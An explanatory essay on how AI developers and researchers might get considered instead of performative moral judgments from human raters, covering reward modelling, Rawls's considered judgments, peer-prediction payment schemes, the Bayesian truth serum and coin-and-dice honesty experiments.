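# Getting considered rather than performative moral judgments from human raters

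## What makes a moral judgment performative or reflective, and how one could tell

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' replies, and use those judgments to train and test later versions. A *rater* is anyone who does this work, for pay or by invitation. Many of the judgments are about fact or style, such as whether a calculation is right or a summary is clear. Some are moral, such as whether a request deserves help, whether a reply could do harm, or whether a user who has behaved badly should be told so. Moral questions have no answer key, so the raters' judgments become the standard, and faults in those judgments can pass into the AI system.

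A *performative judgment* is a moral verdict shaped by how it will make the speaker look, to others or to themselves. A *reflective judgment*, which philosophers also call a considered judgment, is a verdict the person still holds after considering the facts, the reasons and the other side. Researchers in several fields have tried to get fewer performative judgments and more reflective ones by changing how they ask. Their methods fall into five groups: anonymity, payment for honesty, time and deliberation, requests for reasons, and first-person questions.

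A user tells a chatbot that she read her partner's messages without asking, and she wants to know how to apologise. The developer asks a rater to pick the better of two candidate replies. One scolds her for violating her partner's privacy and says she should ask herself what kind of person does that. The other helps her word an apology that admits what she did and makes no excuses.

### How raters' verdicts reach a model

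Choices between two replies are the classic route. The developer collects many of them and trains a *reward model*, a model that predicts which outputs people will prefer by giving each reply a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

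The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

The formula has no term for a rater's reasons for choosing a reply. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters privately prefer the helpful reply and the other 30 prefer the scolding one. If all 100 pick the reply they prefer, the helpful reply leads by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If 25 of those 70 instead pick the scolding reply because it looks more principled, the split becomes 45 to 55. The helpful reply then trails by about 0.20, and training pushes the chatbot towards scolding.

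Random clicking weakens a majority, whereas a shared push in one direction can reverse it. If half of the 100 raters click at random, the expected split is 60 to 40, and the helpful reply's lead shrinks to about 0.41 but does not disappear. Hasty errors are not always random, though. *Snap moralism*, meaning quick condemnation or punitiveness that the same person would soften or drop on reflection, pushes hasty raters in the same direction.

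Researchers also collect verdicts by asking raters to label short descriptions of acts as acceptable or wrong, then train or test models on the labels. Developers ask the public what principles a model should follow, which OpenAI calls collective alignment. As part of that work, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries for *CoVal*. Each participant saw up to 20 value-laden prompts and ranked four replies to each. They then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

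One of the *CoVal* prompts resembles the case of the partner's messages, with a less sympathetic user. A manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants' ratings were positive both for stating a clear moral objection and for keeping a neutral tone "instead of scolding or applauding the user". The researchers reduced the list to four highly rated and compatible criteria, which included neither of these.

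Leading developers now also write down the behaviour they want from their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public document of rules and defaults that the company trains towards, evaluates against, and revises partly in response to public feedback. Anthropic has a constitution that states how Claude should behave. In its September 2026 system card for two Claude models, the company describes the constitution's values as the aim of post-training, the stage after the initial training on text.

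Neither company has stopped using raters. Anthropic states in the same system card that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to work on real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies. One instruction guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and judging replies by that standard is close to choosing between scolding and helping. It is unclear how much of the final training signal comes from such ratings, and how much of that is moral.

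Some of the work has also moved from choosing between replies to writing the criteria for choosing. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes projects in which hundreds of people write sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal. Mercor, a company that sells such data, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. A performative judgment probably matters more in this work than in a single comparison, because a developer can apply one performative criterion ("the reply should make clear that snooping is wrong") to thousands of replies.

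### Answering for an audience and answering in haste

Saying what looks good and not thinking are separate faults in raters, with separate causes, though people often confuse them.

Performative judgments come from *image concern*, the value people place on being seen as good, whether by others or by themselves. In surveys, one result is *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give the answer that one expects others to approve of. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews evidence that people also act to protect their own view of themselves, and that this affects private decisions and even answers to anonymous surveys. A rater working alone may therefore still want to see themselves as someone who objects to snooping.

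Raters judge hastily when they lack time, attention or information. A hasty rater wants to get the answer right, or at least isn't trying to impress anyone, but may miss that the user has already admitted fault, or react to the word "messages" and move on.

Four raters looking at the apology case show how freely the two faults combine:

- A rater who once did the same thing sees at a glance that the user is sorry. He picks the helpful reply in five seconds and would pick it again after an hour. He is quick and sincere.
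- Another takes five seconds to pick the scolding reply, because helping feels like something a lax person would do. Her answer is quick and performative.
- A third spends ten minutes on it. He imagines how the partner feels, asks whether help with the wording would let the user off too lightly, and settles on the helpful reply. He is slow and sincere.
- The fourth also spends ten minutes, and writes a careful paragraph on trust and consent. She had chosen the scolding reply on sight, with her reviewer in mind, and the paragraph is there to make the choice look thoughtful. Her answer is slow and a performance.

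A researcher can therefore learn little from response times about whether a person is sincere, and less than one might expect about what that person will conclude. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) examines the psychologist Joshua Greene's influential theory, which links fast, automatic thinking to judgments that some acts are off limits whatever good they do, and slow, controlled thinking to judgments that weigh up total harm. The evidence came mostly from dilemmas about killing one person to save several. Early experiments found that people took longer to endorse the killing, but the difference did not hold up once researchers controlled the test cases better. In another experiment, a distracting task slowed people's harm-weighing judgments but did not make them less common. Kahane argues that controlled thinking supports deliberation that can end in either kind of judgment. He also notes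 that slow reasoning may only rationalise a first intuition, as it does for the fourth rater above.

Performative judgments favour whatever the audience likes, so they can be lenient as well as harsh. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and it marks a reply as a violation for starting by asking the user to justify the idea ethically. A contractor who knows that preference and expects a reviewer to check the work has a reason to choose the helpful reply to the apologising user, whatever the contractor thinks of her.

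Ordinary rating work encourages both faults. 科技迷M describes a worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who had to agree to monitoring software on her computer before she could start. After her first project disappeared without warning, she accepted another on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and the introductory call. The new task involved judging, among other things, whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems US data workers face. Time pressure makes raters hurry, and unclear metrics give them reason to guess what the checker wants to see.

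Different causes need different remedies. Giving raters more time won't help if they use it to compose a better performance, and anonymity won't correct a misreading of the prompt.

### Rawls's considered judgments

The standard account of a reflective judgment comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he wanted a reasonable way to settle conflicts between people's interests. He proposed identifying the moral judgments most worth trusting and then looking for principles that would reproduce them, case by case.

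Rawls first defined a competent moral judge. Such a judge needs only normal intelligence, along with knowledge of ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which for Rawls means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, staying willing to reconsider, and trying to allow for one's own biases. Finally, the judge understands the interests at stake, through experience or imagination, and gives each of them the care they would give their own. Rawls deliberately left the judge's conclusions out of the definition. A definition of reflective raters should leave out their conclusions too, because a researcher who counted the gentle answer as the reflective one would have decided the result in advance.

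Then come seven conditions on the judgment itself:

1. The judge is safe from all reasonably foreseeable consequences of the verdict, such as punishment for deciding one way.
2. As far as possible, the judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and not especially difficult one. Hypothetical cases do not count.
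4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the verdict.
6. The verdict is stable: competent judges reach the same one on similar cases at other times and places.
7. The verdict is intuitive, in the sense that the judge does not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

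Rawls points out that an intuitive verdict can follow a long inquiry into the facts, and can even draw on a common-sense rule such as keeping one's promises, so "intuitive" here does not mean impulsive.

Twenty years later, Rawls gave a more compact version in *A Theory of Justice*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises it as the ability, opportunity and desire to reach the right decision. The person is well enough informed to reach it, is not frightened or upset, and wants to reach it, with nothing to gain or lose from the result. Rawls still set aside judgments made with hesitation. The remaining judgments are starting points, which a person may revise after comparing them with general principles and the arguments for them.

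Rating work meets some of these conditions better than others. Monitoring and review weaken the first, because a rater who could lose work over an unpopular verdict is not safe from its consequences. Pay is compatible with the second if the rater earns the same whichever reply they choose. A contractor on a project like the one Cox describes judges real conversations, which satisfies the third condition better than an invented dilemma would. The apology case does not meet the fourth, because nobody hears from the partner.

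Rawls's seventh condition excludes judgments reached by applying a principle, because they cannot independently test that principle. The instruction guides that developers give raters can make their judgments fail this condition. If a guide tells raters to prefer warm replies and they do, their choices show that they can follow the guide. The developer cannot then cite those choices as evidence that people want warm replies.

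Two of the conditions look too strict for this purpose. Rawls's stability requires agreement between judges. He says that if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way, and a third cannot decide, none of them has given a considered judgment. That rule might leave few considered judgments on the contested prompts in *CoVal*. It makes more sense to ask whether each person holds to their own verdict. The requirement of confidence also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with some far-right commitments who also feels a weak, half-formed pull towards equality and liberty. Excluding this person's hesitant judgments would protect the far-right commitments by removing the doubts about them. A developer who dropped every unsure rater would run a similar risk.

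### What each technique changes for the rater

In the apology case, the five techniques would alter the rater's task as follows:

- **Anonymity:** the rater makes the same choice, knowing that nobody can connect it to them.
- **Payment for honesty:** the rater makes the choice, perhaps also predicts what other raters will choose, and earns an amount set by a rule meant to make the honest answer pay best.
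- **Time and deliberation:** the rater has to wait, hear the partner's side, or discuss the case with others before choosing.
- **Reasons or a considered verdict:** the rater has to explain the choice, or say which reply they would still stand by after thinking it over.
- **First-person framing:** the rater answers "If you had read your partner's messages and wanted to apologise, which reply would you want?"

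Unlike the others, first-person framing replaces the question. A rater might want help for themselves and still sincerely believe that other people deserve a scolding. If the answers change, the raters may have stopped performing, or they may just be answering a different question.

### Four yardsticks for a better answer

To say that any of these techniques works, a researcher needs a way to recognise an improvement. Studies use four.

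The cleanest yardstick for honesty is a *known true distribution*. The researcher asks a question for which they know how honest answers should be spread across a group, but not what any one person's answer should be. If 300 people roll a die in private and report the number, about 50 should report a six. If a six earns a bonus and 90 people report one, roughly 40 of them are probably lying. A technique that brings the count back towards 50 has made people more honest. Moral opinions offer no equivalent, because nobody knows what share of raters privately think the apologising user deserves a scolding. Applying the result to moral opinions assumes that whatever stops people lying about a die roll also stops them giving performative judgments. The yardstick also measures only honesty, so it can't detect a thoughtless opinion that is honestly reported.

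*Stability over time* is closer to the idea of reflection. The researcher asks the same question some weeks later and counts how many answers stay the same. This check is useful because some raters of AI outputs do reverse themselves, but the raw percentage overstates how many raters have settled views. With two replies to choose from, a person who tosses a coin each time will match their earlier answer half the time. If half the raters have settled views and the other half toss coins, 75% of the answers will repeat. Performative answers can also be stable, since a rater who wants to look principled will probably still want to weeks later. And a rater who changes their mind after learning something new has done what reflection requires, but the changed answer lowers the stability score.

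A third check is *consistency across equivalent wordings*. A rater who prefers the helpful reply should still prefer it when the two replies swap places on the screen, or when the question is which reply is worse. This catches inattention well but does little to detect performance, because a rater who condemns everything is perfectly consistent. People can also disagree about which wordings are equivalent. "She read his messages" and "she snooped through his phone" can describe the same act, but the second contains a verdict, so a thoughtful person might reasonably judge the two differently.

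Finally, researchers look for *agreement with costly choices*, meaning whether the verdict matches what the person does when money, time or comfort is at stake. For example, a rater who picks the scolding reply could get the chance to give up part of their fee to have the chatbot send it. This seems the most direct test of sincerity, because stating a verdict requires no sacrifice. But people may also make sacrifices for an audience, including themselves. Self-image affects charitable giving, for example, and Bénabou and Henkel also connect it to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. The measure also picks up wealth and willpower along with conviction, since people can sincerely believe they should call their parents more often and still not do it.

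Agreement among raters doesn't show whether their judgments are reflective or performative. In *CoVal*, Hitzig and colleagues tested their criteria on 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the first study and 297 were new. An individual rater preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the criteria capture something people share, which is what the researchers set out to test. But what they share may not be a conviction, because both groups might want to look good in the same way.

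All four yardsticks test whether a verdict really belongs to the person who gave it, not whether it is right. Imagine a rater who believes that a husband is entitled to read his wife's messages but that she isn't entitled to read his. He reports this belief honestly, repeats it next month, gives the same answer however the question is worded, and lives by it even though it harms his marriage, so he passes every test. Meeting Rawls's conditions doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide well and still confidently reach a grossly mistaken verdict. Developers have no independent set of correct answers to check the rater's verdict against. OpenAI acknowledges that its models often work in areas with "no one morally correct answer" that everyone could accept.

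## What the theory of honest payment guarantees for moral questions

A developer can pay raters for correct answers even when those answers can only be checked later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation app whose users judge which of two AI-written traffic reports is right. The platform later checks the reports against road sensors and gives the more accurate users more influence in the next round. No such measurement can settle whether someone who read her partner's messages deserves a scolding, so a developer cannot pay a rater for being right about it.

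Economists call a payment scheme *incentive-compatible* if, under stated assumptions, raters earn the most by answering honestly. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have designed several such schemes for questions without an answer key. The proofs for these schemes rest on assumptions about what raters believe and want, and some of those assumptions are hard to defend for moral opinions.

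### Golden questions

A developer can still hide questions with known answers, called *golden questions*, among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that pays every rater a base wage, plus a bonus for those who do well enough on the golden questions. In one version of the model, a rater either judges an item carefully or picks at random, and the golden questions give an estimate of how often the rater takes care. The paper concludes that golden questions must have highly certain answers and must look like ordinary ones, since raters who can spot a test will save their effort for it.

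Golden questions need answers that are certain, so they can only cover moral cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as a reply that mocks a grieving user. A rater can get all of those right and still give performative answers on contested cases, where that matters most. If the developer instead declares a correct answer to a contested case, the bonus rewards raters for agreeing with the developer.

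Expert review has a similar weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that two careful raters may legitimately prefer different replies, so a mismatch with an expert is weak evidence about effort. They propose checking whether each rater is self-consistent. This should catch random clicking but, like other consistency checks, would miss raters who consistently give performative judgments.

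### Paying raters for what their answers predict

*Peer prediction* schemes pay raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, without using a known correct answer. The crudest scheme pays two raters whenever they agree, so a rater with an unusual opinion expects to earn more by hiding it.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way round this. Their example is a product that may be good or poor, with equal probability. A good product satisfies 85% of users and a poor one satisfies 45%, so a typical user has a 65% chance of being satisfied. The scheme then works as follows:

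1. A rater tries the product and reports "satisfied" or "dissatisfied".
2. The organiser uses the report to update the odds that the product is good, and from those odds forecasts what another rater will say. After a report of "satisfied", the forecast is a 71% chance that the other rater is satisfied too. After "dissatisfied", it is 54%.
3. The organiser looks at the other rater's actual report and pays the first rater the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave it.

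A rater who disliked the product still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the next person liked it, so a payment for agreement would tempt her to lie. Under the logarithmic rule, honesty earns her an average of 0.54 × ln(0.54) + 0.46 × ln(0.46), or −0.69. If she lies, the organiser uses the wrong forecast and she earns an average of 0.54 × ln(0.71) + 0.46 × ln(0.29), or −0.75. The organiser can add a constant to the payments so that nobody has to pay to take part. The rater doesn't do this arithmetic herself and only has to trust that the organiser will do it properly and that the other rater will be honest.

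That last condition is a problem. If everyone reports "satisfied" whatever they experienced, each rater earns ln(0.71), or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if everyone is honest. A rater who alone switched to "dissatisfied" would earn only ln(0.54), or −0.62. Game theorists call a pattern of behaviour an *equilibrium* if nobody can do better by departing from it alone. Honest reporting is one equilibrium here, but always reporting "satisfied" is another, and it pays more.

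Miller and colleagues note that raters might collude, but that the whole group cannot profit at once if the organiser funds each rater's payment out of the other raters' payments. This removes only the collective gain, and a rater who expects everyone else to say "satisfied" still does best by saying it too. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), a later version for single questions makes honesty pay strictly more than any other equilibrium. However, the organiser must know exactly what raters believed before they saw the case, which seems hard to know for moral opinions.

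### Comparing answers across many cases

Raters usually judge many cases, and Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the extra cases to measure what they call blind agreement, the agreement two raters would reach without looking at the cases. In a simple form of their scheme, a rater earns 1 point if she and a peer agree on a case they both judged. She loses 1 point if her answer on a second case matches the peer's answer on an unrelated third case.

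A rater who condemns everything gains nothing under this payment rule. If her peer does the same, their answers always match, on both the shared case and the unrelated ones, so her total is zero. A rater who tosses a coin also averages zero. Honest raters do better because they agree more often about the same case than about different cases. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two honest raters agree on a shared case 70% of the time. Each gives the first answer 55% of the time and the second 45%, so on unrelated cases they match with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. Honest raters therefore earn about 0.195 points per round.

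The original scheme handled only two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues extended it to any number by counting two answers as a match if they appear together on the same case more often than they would by chance. "Wrong" from one rater and "very wrong" from another might therefore match. The researchers proved that no strategy pays more than honesty and that any strategy that ignores the case pays less. Two raters and three cases are enough if the organiser knows which answers tend to go together. If not, the organiser can estimate this from a large number of cases.

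For moral questions this is an improvement because raters no longer profit from condemning everything, though they can still profit from a performance that varies with the case. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raised the general problem in a 2016 paper subtitled *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, which Shnayder and colleagues discuss. If all the raters can see an easily observed signal that the organiser did not intend to measure, they may earn more by reporting that signal instead.

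Suppose raters ignore their own opinions and condemn an act whenever the description contains a loaded word such as "snooped" or "cheated". Such a word appears in half the cases, and raters spot it reliably enough to agree 95% of the time. On unrelated cases they agree half the time, so they earn 0.45 points per round. That is more than twice what the honest raters earned above, and they hardly have to think. Raters would earn just as much by relying on a shared sense of which answer sounds principled.

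Gao and colleagues propose to fix this by checking a random sample of answers against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider such checks very wasteful at the scale needed to create the right incentives, and contested moral cases have no truth to check against. Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that each case has a hidden true answer, which a rater who makes an effort is more likely than not to find. Later schemes drop that assumption and need only correlated opinions, so they can be used for moral questions, but they also reward anything raters have in common.

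### The Bayesian truth serum

The economist Drazen Prelec took another approach in 2004. His *Bayesian truth serum* asks each rater for two things: their own answer, and a prediction of how everyone's answers will divide. It rewards answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. If a rater gives answer k, the score is

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} \;+\; \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

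Here x̄ₖ is the share of raters who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it. The second part scores the accuracy of this rater's predictions, where yⱼ is the share they predicted for answer j. This score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The organiser chooses the positive number α to set how much it counts.

Suppose raters are asked whether it was wrong to read the partner's messages. The group predicts that 25% will say "not wrong", and 40% do. Raters who gave that answer each earn ln(0.40/0.25), or +0.47, on the first part of the score. Those who said "wrong" each get ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, because their answer was less common than predicted. A rater who predicted the 25–75 split loses another 0.05α for inaccuracy, while one who predicted 10–90 loses 0.31α.

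A geometric mean multiplies the n predictions together and takes the nth root, so it falls below the ordinary average whenever predictions differ. Schoenegger (2021), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, illustrates this with five people choosing the better philosopher, John Locke or Mary Astell. Two of the five (40%) choose Locke. The five predictions for Locke's share are 65%, 30%, 20%, 55% and 30%, which average 40% but have a geometric mean of 36.45%. Locke counts as surprisingly common because his actual share is above the geometric mean. So does Astell, with 60% of the votes against a geometric mean of 57.29%. Majority and minority answers can both earn a positive score, so the scheme doesn't simply favour contrarians.

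The serum relies on a person's own opinion being evidence about other people's. Suppose raters think the share of people answering "not wrong" is either 20% or 60%, and consider the two equally likely. A rater who thinks the act was not wrong was three times as likely to hold that opinion if the share is 60% as if it is 20%, so she now puts the chance of the higher figure at 75% and expects a share of 50%. A rater who thinks the act was wrong updates in the other direction and expects 33%.

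The first rater can work out that people who disagree with her will underestimate how common her view is, so it will probably be more common than the group predicts. If everyone else is honest and the group is large, her expected score on the first part is +0.11 if she says "not wrong" and −0.19 if she says "wrong". The same reasoning favours honesty for a rater on the other side. Schoenegger connects this reasoning to a well-replicated finding in psychology, the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their views, whether they are in the majority or the minority.

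The method looks suited to moral questions because the organiser never needs to know the right answer. A commentary called *Surprising Popularity* gives the morality of abortion as a possible application. It discusses a related use of the same data, in which an answer's surprising popularity counts as evidence that the answer is true. That claim doesn't follow from the payment rule, which can give people a reason to report their opinion of abortion honestly without making the surprisingly popular opinion more likely to be correct.

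### Raters with different starting points

Prelec's proof assumes that all raters start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and that two people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it. *Collective Revelation* illustrates this with a question about wine. Each person's preference for red or white is random, like a coin toss, and everyone knows the distribution behind the tosses.

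People, however, get their moral opinions partly from families, religions and friends, and they know roughly how common those opinions are. Consider a rater who thinks that reading a partner's messages is fine, and who has learned from many arguments that hardly anyone agrees with her. She expects 10% of raters to say "not wrong", but she expects the group to predict 25%, because most people have never had those arguments. By her own estimate, answering honestly earns ln(0.10/0.25), or −0.92, while condemning the act earns ln(0.90/0.75), or +0.18. To be tempted to lie, she has to believe that other people overestimate how popular her opinion is, not just that it is unpopular.

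Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call the assumption of shared starting beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They prove that a large and varied pool approximately restores the guarantee for their own scheme, in which "experts" forecast one participant's answer after seeing another's. They built the scheme for language models and tested it on them. The proof still assumes that everyone's starting beliefs come from one common distribution and that the differences between them are bounded.

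Suppose there are two possible answers and both of their formula's measures of variation equal 1, which keeps any two people's starting probabilities for an answer within a factor of about 2.7. According to the formula, about 1,300 participants and the same number of experts are then enough to be 95% sure that nobody can gain more than 0.1 points by lying. A smaller pool might also be enough, since the formula doesn't necessarily give the minimum.

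The original serum also depends on group size, because Prelec's theorem concerns a group so large that no single answer noticeably changes the totals. In a group of five, one rater's answer changes the share choosing that answer by 20 percentage points. Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that this makes the serum impractical for ordinary rating work, because the cost rises with every additional rater on each case. They also describe a version that works for small groups, but raters can earn the maximum in it by all blindly giving the same answer. A survey with about a thousand participants, like *CoVal*, could come closer to the theorem's conditions than a dataset with one or two raters for each pair of replies.

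### When most raters perform

Performative judgment violates the remaining assumption, that other raters are honest. Suppose most raters say "wrong" because it looks better. The group predicts that 80% will say it, and 90% do. Raters who perform then earn ln(0.90/0.80), or +0.12. The few who sincerely answer "not wrong" earn ln(0.10/0.20), or −0.69, so the scheme penalizes them for being honest.

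The result depends on whether raters correctly anticipate how much the others will perform. Here are the scores when 90% say "wrong", assuming for simplicity that all raters make the same prediction:

| Predicted share saying "wrong" | Score for "wrong" | Score for "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.12 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.05 | +0.69 |

In the middle row, raters know exactly how the others will answer. Neither answer pays more, so even a slight wish to look good determines which one they give. In the bottom row, raters expect more condemnation than there is, and the serum pays well for dissent. It may therefore work best on topics where people privately disagree with a norm and overestimate others' support for it.

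Dasgupta and Ghosh note in the serum's favour that raters earn at least as much when everyone is honest as they do in any other equilibrium. Raters who could agree in advance to be honest would have good reason to do so. But a rater working alone can't make such an agreement and has to guess what the others are doing.

How often paid raters settle on a dishonest equilibrium is unclear. Shnayder and colleagues find the evidence for it compelling, but they also cite a study in which it did not seem to be a problem. The questions in that study had many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to converge on one. Converging is much easier when a moral question has only two answers and one is plainly more respectable.

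Schoenegger explains that experimenters who use the serum usually tell people only that honest answers earn more, and do not describe the formula. Participants in a short survey have little chance to exploit a rule they haven't seen. But the promise itself may then be what changes their answers, and it is true only if the assumptions hold. Contractors who rate replies for months could also learn from their earnings which answers actually pay more.

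### Honest reports of first reactions

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only honesty, not reflection. A rater who condemns the user on sight and faithfully reports that judgment meets all of the serum's requirements, so the method does not filter out snap moralism.

Some of the schemes do reward effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh designed theirs so that looking carefully at each case pays better than guessing, and Miller and colleagues show that an organiser can increase the payments until the extra earnings make the work worthwhile. In both papers, effort earns more because it gives the rater information that helps predict a peer's answer. This makes sense for spotting an offensive image, but it is less clear for a moral question, where an hour's thought may lead a person away from what most people say.

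Suppose raters report their first reactions, condemn half the cases, and agree with each other about a shared case 70% of the time. In the scheme with many cases, each earns 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 points per round. One rater starts thinking harder and changes her mind on a fifth of the cases, in ways unrelated to her peers' reactions. She now agrees with them 62% of the time and earns 0.12 points, so reflection cuts her bonus by 40% and also takes more time. If her peers also reflected and reached similar conclusions, she would be better off reflecting too. Both hasty and thoughtful answers can therefore be equilibria.

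Miller and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which they call the problem of the Yes-Man. In their example, an economist on a panel has her own opinion of a research proposal and some idea of what the computer scientists will think. If the organiser asks only for her opinion, she can sometimes earn more by shading it towards what she expects them to say. When a rater has a separate hunch about what the next rater will say, no payment rule can elicit her own opinion alone. Almost everyone has such a hunch about moral questions. The best remedy they offer is to ask about each relevant dimension separately, so that the rater holds back nothing that would help predict the next answer. For the apology case, a developer might ask whether the reply is kind, whether it is honest about the harm, and whether it would help the user. The developer would still have to decide how to combine the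 answers into one moral verdict.

### Outbidding the wish to look good

Peer prediction usually assumes that raters care about their answers only because of the payment. Shnayder and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and rule out, for example, a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. A rater who cares how her answers make her look also breaks the assumption, because she values giving one of the answers regardless of the payment.

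Miller and colleagues consider raters who report whatever will improve others' opinion of them, and propose multiplying all the payments until honesty is worth more than any outside benefit up to a chosen size. In their product example, honesty was better than lying by only about 0.06 points. If looking good is worth 30 cents to a rater, each point would have to be worth about $5. The payment for one judgment would then vary by about $4.50, depending on what another rater happened to say. The developer would also have to guess how much looking good is worth, which will differ by rater and topic.

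Paying more per point encourages honesty only if the honest answer already pays more. In the case above, where 90% say "wrong" against a predicted 80%, the performative answer scores 0.81 points more than the sincere one, so every extra dollar per point adds 81 cents to the reward for hiding a sincere opinion. A developer might do better to reduce what raters gain from performing, for instance by changing who can see their answers.

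### Bonuses with a cut-off

The standard proofs also assume that each additional point is worth the same to a rater, but real bonuses often have a cut-off. Schoenegger, for instance, paid a £1 bonus only to participants who scored in the top third. A rater who wants to clear a cut-off may prefer a risky answer to one with a higher expected score.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can undo an otherwise sound scheme. One of its examples is the *peer truth serum*, which is a different scheme from Prelec's despite its name. It pays raters for matching a peer, and the payment is 1 divided by the matched answer's usual share, so rarer answers pay more. Suppose 20% of people usually answer "not wrong". A match on that answer pays 5 points, and a match on "wrong" pays 1.25. If two honest raters both say "not wrong" 12% of the time and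 both say "wrong" 72% of the time, honesty earns 0.12 × 5 + 0.72 × 1.25, or 1.5 points on average. Always saying "not wrong" earns an average of only 0.20 × 5, or 1 point, but it gives a 20% chance of scoring 5, compared with 12% for honesty. If only a score of 5 wins the bonus, a rater has a better chance of winning it by ignoring the case and saying "not wrong".

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard. A scheme is *stochastically dominant truthful* if, when everyone else is honest, honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. A rater who prefers a higher score then gains nothing by being dishonest, wherever the cut-off falls. The standard doesn't cover a rater who would give up some of the score to look good. Zhang and colleagues found no existing scheme that meets it without strong assumptions about how raters'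 opinions relate.

One solution, which Miller and colleagues had already suggested for raters who dislike risk, is a lottery in which the score sets the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize. A score halfway between the lowest and highest possible gives a 50% chance. Raising the average score then always raises the chance of winning, so raters gain nothing by gambling. But the lottery adds noise, because a careful rater can easily lose while a careless one wins. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by splitting the cases into groups, holding a lottery for each, and averaging the results.

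They also propose a new scheme, *enforced agreement*, which fixes in advance how many times each answer may count. Suppose the organiser allows 50 verdicts of "wrong" in 100 cases. If a rater gives 80, the organiser flips 30 of them at random before counting her matches with a peer, so she gains nothing by calling more cases wrong than she believes are wrong. In most of their simulations with two possible answers, enforced agreement with an even split tracked raters' effort better than the other schemes that met the standard. Enforced agreement doesn't meet the standard when there are more than two answers, so a developer could use it for choices between two replies but would lose the stronger guarantee on a seven-point scale of wrongness.

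## Experiments that pay people for honest answers

Researchers can only test whether the Bayesian truth serum makes people more honest if they can detect dishonesty. The earliest convincing trials therefore used coins, dice and invented facts. Later trials tested moral and political opinions, and their results are much weaker.

### Coins and dice

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments with 8,765 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one experiment, participants tossed a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would include about 50% tails, but the control group reported 43%. The group given the truth serum read that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, that it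 would score their answers, and that the top-scoring third would earn an extra 50 cents. This group reported 47% tails. If nobody lied against their own interest, the control group misreported about 14% of their tails as heads, and the serum group about 6%.

In another experiment, participants rolled a die five times and earned a cent for each point they reported. The serum again brought the reports closer to an even spread, but they were still not even. Letting some participants also see the current score for each answer as they chose made no significant further difference to how often they reported each number. Frank and colleagues also paid control groups as much as the serum groups could expect to earn, but the extra pay did not make them more honest.

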